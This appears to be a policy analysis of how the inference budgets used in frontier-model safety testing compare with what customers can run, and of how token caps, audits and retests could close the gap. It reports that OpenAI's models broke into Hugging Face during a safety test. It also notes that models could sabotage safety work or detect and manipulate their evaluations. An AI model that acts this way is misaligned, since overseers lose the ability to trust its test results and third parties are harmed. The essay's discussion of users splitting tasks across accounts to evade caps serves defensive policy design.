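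*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while a preview of Deep Think, which uses more compute, scored 45.1% at 100 times the cost. That is 7 points per tenfold increase in spending, close to the 6.3 points per tenfold increase in tokens that AISI measured on Humanity's Last Exam. Puzzle scores are weak evidence about weapons or hacking capabilities, but a 14-point gain on tests of those capabilities would be enough to cross many thresholds.

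Google released an upgraded Deep Think in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* for the new version describes benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics, code, physics, quantum mechanics and chemistry. The chemistry scores may be loosely relevant to one of Google's risk domains, but they don't measure whether the model could help someone make a weapon. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that on safety Google had provided "actual nothing at time of release".

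In August 2025, Google published a model card for an earlier generation of Deep Think, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no Deep Think entry between those for Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated 19 February 2026. The company may still have tested the Deep Think upgrade without publishing the results.

The dispute changed when it became less clear which model the upgrade used. Mowshowitz and others first believed the upgrade was Gemini 3 Pro with a better scaffold and more compute. In that case, the November report would have covered the model, and only the budget would have been new. They later concluded it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which Google published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) about a week after the upgrade. Any safety results in that card reached the public after customers started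 using the model through Deep Think.

The puzzle scores suggest that the new model mattered more than the extra compute. Mahajan's post reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in its ordinary setting, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It also reports 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which DeepLearning.AI's article places just behind the upgraded Deep Think. If Deep Think did run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model added 46 points and Deep Think mode perhaps 6 or 7 more, although scores near the top of a test have less room to rise. Comparing only the two Deep Think scores would then greatly overstate the effect of the extra compute.

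Noam Brown of OpenAI thought the critics were focusing on the wrong problem. When he replied, people still believed that only the budget had changed. He argued that anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more inference compute could already get capabilities "far beyond Gemini 3 Deep Think". On this view, a separate report for each mode would not help much, since users can build their own modes. It also implies that companies should revise frameworks that date from before inference compute mattered so much.

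Brown's argument supports testing the ordinary model at higher budgets, but it gives no reassurance about a mode that nobody tested. A built-in mode also changes who can use the capability, because building a good scaffold takes skill and time, while a Deep Think subscriber only has to select a setting.

Google relied on its results for Gemini 3 Pro when it released Gemini 3 Flash, because Flash is less capable. If the stronger model stays under a threshold, the weaker one very probably does too. With a high-compute mode, the developer does the reverse, testing the weaker setting and drawing a conclusion about the stronger one. For the reasoning to be sound, the developer would have to test the highest setting on sale and apply the results to everything below it.

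### Test limits and the highest settings on sale

The table compares the highest setting each developer sold with what it reported testing. For entries marked "Not checked", the developer may or may not have published the information.

| System | What the developer reported testing | Highest setting on sale |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | near-final version; 60 rounds of tool use and 12 attempts per hacking task; token limit not disclosed | o1 pro |
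| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Thinking, with Pro also tested on biology | GPT-5 Pro |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Thinking; no published safety results for Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | ordinary setting, with Pro tested in certain cases | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026 upgrade) | Gemini 3 Pro; no published safety results for the upgrade at release | Deep Think |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | not checked | not checked |

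Customers can use more inference on a task than even the last column shows, since someone with access to Pro can run it fifty times on one problem or call it from a scaffold for a week.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that TerminalBench scores kept rising even at ten times the token budget that public evaluations typically report. Most scores are published without the token budget used, so readers usually can't tell how much of that improvement a developer's test included.

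OpenAI (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, whose card dates from September 2026, is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. This result doesn't depend on the test budget in the same way, because OpenAI makes no claim of inability that a larger budget could overturn. The budget still matters in any domain where OpenAI places the model below a threshold.

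Astra's hacking scores also rise with extra attempts. The tasks in SRE-Bench involve working out how a program operates without its source code. According to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 88.0% of them on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 55.9% to 68.7%, far short of the 96% that four independent attempts would give if every task were equally hard.

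OpenAI has since put Astra into a product that runs for much longer than a single request. On 29 September it added an appendix to Astra's card about "dots", which it describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". An agent that never stops has no obvious largest budget for evaluators to match. OpenAI would first have to decide where one of the agent's tasks ends and the next begins.

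### What outside evaluators can run

Outside testers often have less access to a model than a customer does, which limits how well they can fill these gaps. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can send through it. They reach that limit quickly and can't finish large evaluations before the release.

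Running AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times each, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, would take up to 17.75 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of 1 million tokens a minute, using all of them would take just over 12 days, or 49 days if four groups shared the limit equally. With 10 million tokens per attempt, a group that had the limit to itself could finish in about two and a half days.

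A tester with five days would have to choose the smaller budget, however many tokens customers could use later. If the developer limited customers to 10 million tokens per task, the tester's results would show what customers could do with the system, at least with the same scaffold. Without a cap, the results would be out of date as soon as somebody used more. A low cap therefore helps an outside evaluator more than it helps the developer, which can give its own staff as much access as it likes.

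Test material can cost more than tokens. EquiStamp, which tests models for others, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Each one can sell for $50,000 to $100,000. Ten would cost at least $500,000, compared with a token cost of about $3,500 for AISI's 355 attempts at 50 million tokens each. One AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities instead.

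High-budget tests take place before any user cap applies, and the tests themselves can do harm. For example, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed both the short deadlines and the limited access to companies' freedom to refuse outside testing. An evaluator who insists on more time or a higher limit risks losing access to the next model. That risk also makes it harder for evaluators to complain publicly that a test budget was too small.

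Some evaluators want outside tests to begin while a model is still in training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests. Earlier access would also leave time for longer runs. But evaluators would be testing an unfinished model, as OpenAI did with o1, and would have to repeat at least some of the long runs on the released version.

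## Policies, rules and feasibility studies: keeping the two budgets equal after release

A company can test a model with the same compute limit its customers will have on the day of release, then double the customers' limit a week later. Only its own policy or the law could stop it, and no rule now in force appears to limit customers to the compute that evaluators used. In 2026, Caparelli Piochi was still proposing his link between customers' compute and evaluators' compute as an addition to the EU's code. Ansari reviewed the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code, and found that all three apply to training and none puts an obligation on inference.

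### What binds companies now

The AI Act has legal force, but its wording is a poor fit for inference caps. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the Act covers "models", not "systems". A cap applies to the service through which people use a model, so one company may cap a model that another serves without limit.

The test budget could decide whether the Act's stricter duties apply. According to Caputo, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still count as a systemic risk if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities". Such a model might show them at 50 million tokens per task but not at 2 million. Ord noted that the EU's code of practice, which guides companies in complying with the Act, already requires developers to account for inference compute.

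Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. In it, the company says it can't yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and a rule on token budgets would be even more specific. The threshold for automated AI research does include a limit on cost. A model can meet this threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which means within a factor of five. If those people cost $1 billion a year, the model would apparently qualify even if running it cost $5 billion. This limit concerns what Anthropic itself might spend, not what its customers can.

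OpenAI's policy is about to change. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and its *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework in September 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document that relates its practices to the EU code and California's law but leaves the older framework as the foundation.

OpenAI is now rewriting that framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* lists regular monitoring and protections against dangerous hacking abilities among the planned changes but does not mention test budgets. In practice, OpenAI decides case by case whether a Pro mode needs its own tests, and the rewrite would be a chance to replace that judgement with a rule.

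Whatever Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires about compute, the company put the upgraded Deep Think on sale without publishing safety results for it at the time.

A company can also revise its own policy whenever it likes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If a cap exists only in such a policy, the next version could drop it, so outsiders would want advance notice of any increase, along with the test result that supports it.

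### Stating the cap

A working rule needs a stated cap, evidence that the provider applies it, and a new test before the provider raises it.

The limits that providers publish now are no substitute for a per-task cap. Ansari records that Anthropic's Tier 1 customers can send 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its Tier 4 customers up to 10 million. A Tier 1 customer could therefore put 50 million tokens into one task in about 28 hours, and a Tier 4 customer could do it in five minutes. Tier 4 customers can spend up to $200,000 a month, enough for 20,000 runs at the average price of AISI's hacking runs, which was $10 for up to 50 million tokens.

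To count tokens by task, the provider has to recognise which calls belong together. The signatures that some providers already attach to model reasoning might help. Anthropic adds a cryptographic signature to each block of its model's reasoning, so that its servers can recognise the block when the customer's scaffold sends it back with the next call. Google does something similar, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. In principle, a provider could put a running token total inside the signed block, so that the count follows the task from one call to the next.

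A user could escape this count by opening a new conversation and pasting in a summary of the work so far. Scaffolds already summarize long records this way, so the user would lose little. The provider would also need to cap the account's total use, but a cap low enough to stop one long task would also stop a customer who runs many short ones. Counting is easier when the provider hosts the agent, because its own software starts and ends each run.

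The statement also has to cover every service where the model is available. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as its own, and Ansari notes that Anthropic's signatures work on all three. Unless the three companies share a count of usage, a user could reach the cap on one service, continue the work on the next, and use three times the cap in total.

### Evidence that the provider applies it

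Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers prove their declared budgets with signed API specifications and "audit-grade logs". A signature shows that the provider issued the specification and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the servers comply with it. To check compliance, an auditor needs the logs, which the provider itself writes.

An auditor could check the logs by opening a few ordinary accounts without telling the provider, trying to exceed the cap, and counting the tokens with its own software. Later it would look for its own runs in the logs. If the provider left out one run in twenty at random, an auditor with 60 test runs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At AISI's average price, 60 runs of 50 million tokens would cost about $600. The method would fail if the provider recognised the auditor's accounts or lifted the cap only for particular customers.

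Companies don't keep all their logs for long. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of retention, so the earliest logs of a month-long run could be deleted as the run finishes. An audit of token totals needs only the counts, the times and a label for each task, which a provider could keep for years without storing what anyone wrote. Privacy becomes a problem when the provider wants to catch users who split one job across several sessions, because it has to compare the sessions' contents. Ansari thinks monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

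Ansari also rates how well each mechanism withstands attempts to defeat it. The table gives the ratings that matter most for a cap, against weak, medium and strong opponents in that order. A strong opponent has the resources of a state. "Provider" means whoever runs the servers.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Against users | Against a dishonest provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts for each request | in production | adequate, adequate, adequate | inadequate, partial, inadequate |
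| Account identity and tracing | in production | adequate, partial, inadequate | adequate, partial, inadequate |
| Rate limits | in production | adequate, partial, partial | adequate, partial, partial |
| Signed reasoning and tool calls | in production | adequate, adequate, adequate | adequate, adequate, partial |
| Reports of capability tests | in production, unverified | not applicable | partial, partial, inadequate |
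| Proof from secure hardware of what ran | 2 to 3 years away | not applicable | partial, adequate, partial |

By these ratings, even the strongest user can't make the token meter miscount, but a strong user can defeat the identity checks. So the likely way around the cap is to split one task across several accounts that look unrelated. A provider that wants to rely on a cap should put more effort into linking accounts than into counting tokens.

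The evidence is much thinner when the provider is dishonest. The existing signatures let a company check its own model's output, but they don't let outsiders check it. Reports of capability tests are only the developer's account of what it did. Ansari puts reports that outsiders could verify cryptographically in the "requires R&D" category, roughly five to ten years away. Secure hardware, which can prove to an outsider which program it is running, could be used sooner. Cloud companies already sell it, but none of the four providers in the survey lets customers use it to verify a model's replies.

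These ratings are rough. Ansari assigned them, and a second rater checked readiness for only seven of the twenty mechanisms. The two agreed on five, and the second rater thought signed reasoning was further from ready. Token counts also do better against a medium provider than against a weak one, which is odd. For the next few years, a regulator would probably have to rely on inspections and penalties for false statements, as it does with company accounts.

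### Testing again before the cap rises

Before a provider raises its cap, evaluators have to test the model at the new cap. In the worked case, raising the cap from 2 million to 10 million tokens would leave the model only 2.5 percentage points below the 20% threshold.

Other changes, such as replacing the model with a newer version, offering fine-tuning, adding a tool, or no longer counting cached input, have the same effect as a higher cap and should also require a new test. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry allow one risk analysis to cover a broad category of models, without a new analysis for each release. This saves work, but AISI found that newer models do more with the same tokens, so an analysis based on an older model could underestimate what a newer one can do under the same cap. A single analysis would be safe only if the evaluators had tested the strongest model in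 the category at the highest cap.

The provider can also lower the cap. Ansari notes that changing a quota needs no new infrastructure, so a provider could respond to a newly discovered scaffold on the same day. If the scaffold added 16 points to the 5% in the worked case, users would reach 21%. Assuming the slope stayed the same, a cap of about 1.75 million tokens would bring them just under the threshold, and a cap of about 255,000 would restore the 15-point margin. Customers would notice such a large cut, but the provider would gain time to test again or add other safeguards.

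A test result goes out of date even if the cap never changes. A fellow's analysis for MIRI compared models by half-year of release and found that later ones scored higher with the same number of tokens and could generally use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. The cost of running one set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 per year, though the estimates varied widely. That figure combines cheaper tokens with more efficient models, so a provider can't use it to decide how fast to lower a token cap. If the model stays the same, the result goes out of date more slowly, since only better scaffolds and methods can improve performance. Still, a test with last year's scaffold doesn't measure what users can do with this year's. A rule could give each result an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test, by which evaluators would have to repeat the test with the best scaffolds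 then available.

### Open-weight models

No provider can cap inference on a model that people run on their own machines, and Ansari says that such use leaves nothing to monitor except the chips. Evaluators should therefore start from the most money a plausible attacker could spend, and allow for falling prices, because nobody can recall the weights. If the price of running the model halved every year, $10,000 three years after release would buy what cost $80,000 at release. To cover a budget that size, evaluators would have to run a few very long tests and extrapolate from the results.

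They would also have to test each size of the model separately. The MIRI analysis found that the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench.

Open models also limit what a cap on a hosted model can achieve. The same analysis found that, on a set of hard science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute could match larger ones by using more tokens. The post says they needed about 25 times as many, although the token counts it quotes, 1.6 million and 111,300, give a ratio of only 14. If dangerous tasks followed the same pattern, someone capped at 2 million tokens on a hosted model could get the same results with 28 to 50 million on a weaker downloaded model, then use more tokens to exceed them. This works only until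 extra tokens stop improving the weaker model's results. Still, a developer that sets a cap should check what the best open models can do without one.

Users can also copy some of a capped model's ability into an open one. Caparelli Piochi points out that a small "student" model can learn from a stronger model's output, and says his reforms don't cover this. Someone could collect answers from thousands of short tasks, each under the cap, train an open model on them, and run that model for as long as they liked.

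### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can ignore the cap and the monitoring, and can also fine-tune the model. The test budget should then depend on who might steal the weights. For the most serious biological and chemical threats, Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent PhDs. At the average price of AISI's runs, $1 million would buy 100,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each.

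No evaluator will run that test. In the worked case, the straight line reaches 100% at about 400 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $80,000, so a developer with a curve like that could claim inability against such a team only if it had good evidence of a plateau. Otherwise it has to argue that the theft won't happen. Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, once a model could help well-resourced groups develop new weapons of this kind.

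Some of Ansari's ratings are too generous. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit against a state that runs its own servers, because the state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. But a thief who wants to carry out one attack doesn't need that scale.

### The developer's own use

Employees can use a model before release and may have no limit on inference per task. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable systems account for internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces" and insiders up to and including the chief executive. If a company limits its own staff's runs, evaluators can test at that limit. If it doesn't, they should assume that a run could use as much inference as the company would be willing to pay for.

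Anthropic's factor of five suggests a way to estimate this. A 20-hour task at $100 an hour costs $2,000 in human time, so the company might accept up to $10,000 in compute. At 20 cents per million tokens, the price implied by AISI's runs, $10,000 buys 50 billion tokens, or 500 times what AISI allowed for its 20-hour network attack. The company would pay less than a customer for the same tokens, so it could probably afford more.

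Internal use also changes what the test has to show, partly because the model itself might interfere with the company's safety work or with the training of its successor. Anthropic expects that the argument that a model won't do this may at first rely heavily on an inability claim, meaning that the model isn't capable enough. A score at the customers' cap would not support that claim if the company's own agents run for weeks. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, a problem that a larger test budget wouldn't solve.

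The test has to come before employees start long runs, and evaluators have to run it in a contained environment. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has told reporters that its agents must be trained and tested in isolated environments with limited internet access, according to Business Today. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives alignment tests and close monitoring as the company's measures for internal deployment, neither of which depends on showing that the model is incapable of harm.

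The AI Act may also cover this case. Ansari cites a legal study which found that the Act applies to models used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions, but adds that the duties at the inference stage are still undeveloped.

### What a cap costs people with long tasks

Most users would never notice a cap of 10 million tokens. Performance on AISI's medical questions, for example, stopped improving with extra compute at 16,000 tokens. The cap would affect a small number of people with very long tasks.

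Mathematicians are among them. At AISI's average price per token, Brown's guess of $1,000 to $100,000 for the Erdős disproof would buy 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so a cap of 50 million would be at least 100 times too low. The mathematician could divide the work into pieces that each fit under the cap, but would need to know how, and the hard part was finding the promising line of attack.

Security defenders often need the same ability that the cap is meant to withhold, because a team that searches its own software for flaws does much the same work as an attacker. If criminals can use stolen or open models without a limit, a cap on the best hosted models could leave defenders worse equipped than attackers. The flat results on BOTS v1 don't settle whether this would happen, because its tasks involved investigating attacks rather than finding flaws before attackers do.

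A provider could apply the cap only to hacking and biology. It would then need software that recognises such work, and Ansari rates these filters as adequate only against weak users. A proof about prime numbers is easy to tell from an attack on a network, but a request to find out why a program crashes might be either maintenance or the first step of an attack. With such requests, the provider would have to either cap ordinary programmers or let some attackers through.

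A company that caps tasks at 2 million tokens could also lose its most demanding customers to a competitor that allows 50 million. Those customers would then have the capability anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to follow its strictest recommendations alone: if careful developers hold back and others don't, the least careful ones determine the pace of development. A rule that bound all the large providers would avoid this problem.

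Caputo argues that AI regulation has so far burdened large companies and not their users, and that new rules should preserve this. A low cap burdens users instead. Raising the test budget puts the cost back on the company, and that cost is modest, at about $71,000 for AISI's hacking tasks even with 1 billion tokens per attempt. A company that keeps its customers at 2 million tokens to avoid that cost saves very little money while burdening them. The case for a low cap is much stronger when the company has run the longer test and the model has crossed the threshold.

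### Higher caps for vetted users

In that situation, the company can still offer longer runs to users it has vetted. Providers already relax other safeguards in this way. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests, and OpenAI has loosened restrictions on its GPT-5.6-cyber model for trusted security researchers, according to a Business Today headline.

The usual customer tiers are not a form of vetting, however. Ansari reports that OpenAI's customers qualify for higher usage tiers once they have paid enough, from $5 for the first paid tier to $1,000 for the highest. Criminals can pay these amounts too, so vetting would require users to show who they are and why they need a higher cap.

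Each tier needs its own test, because the two results support different claims. In the worked case, the company could cap the public at 2 million tokens and vetted users at 50 million. The 5% result supports an inability claim for the public, but the 30% result rules one out for vetted users, so the company has to rely on the vetting and on what it can see of their work. If the second test had come out at 12%, the company could have offered everyone 50 million tokens without a separate tier, provided the 8-point margin covered its elicitation gap and sampling error.

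Vetting can also fail because an account is stolen after its owner passes the check. If each of 1,000 vetted accounts had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 63%. With 50 accounts, it would be about 5%. The company can reduce the risk by tying an account to its owner's network addresses, which OpenAI already lets business customers do. It can also grant the higher cap for a single project and withdraw it when the project ends.

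Close monitoring costs less when it covers only a small group of runs. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs. If monitoring long runs added the same percentage to their cost, and those runs made up a tenth of a provider's compute, monitoring only them would add about 2% to the total.
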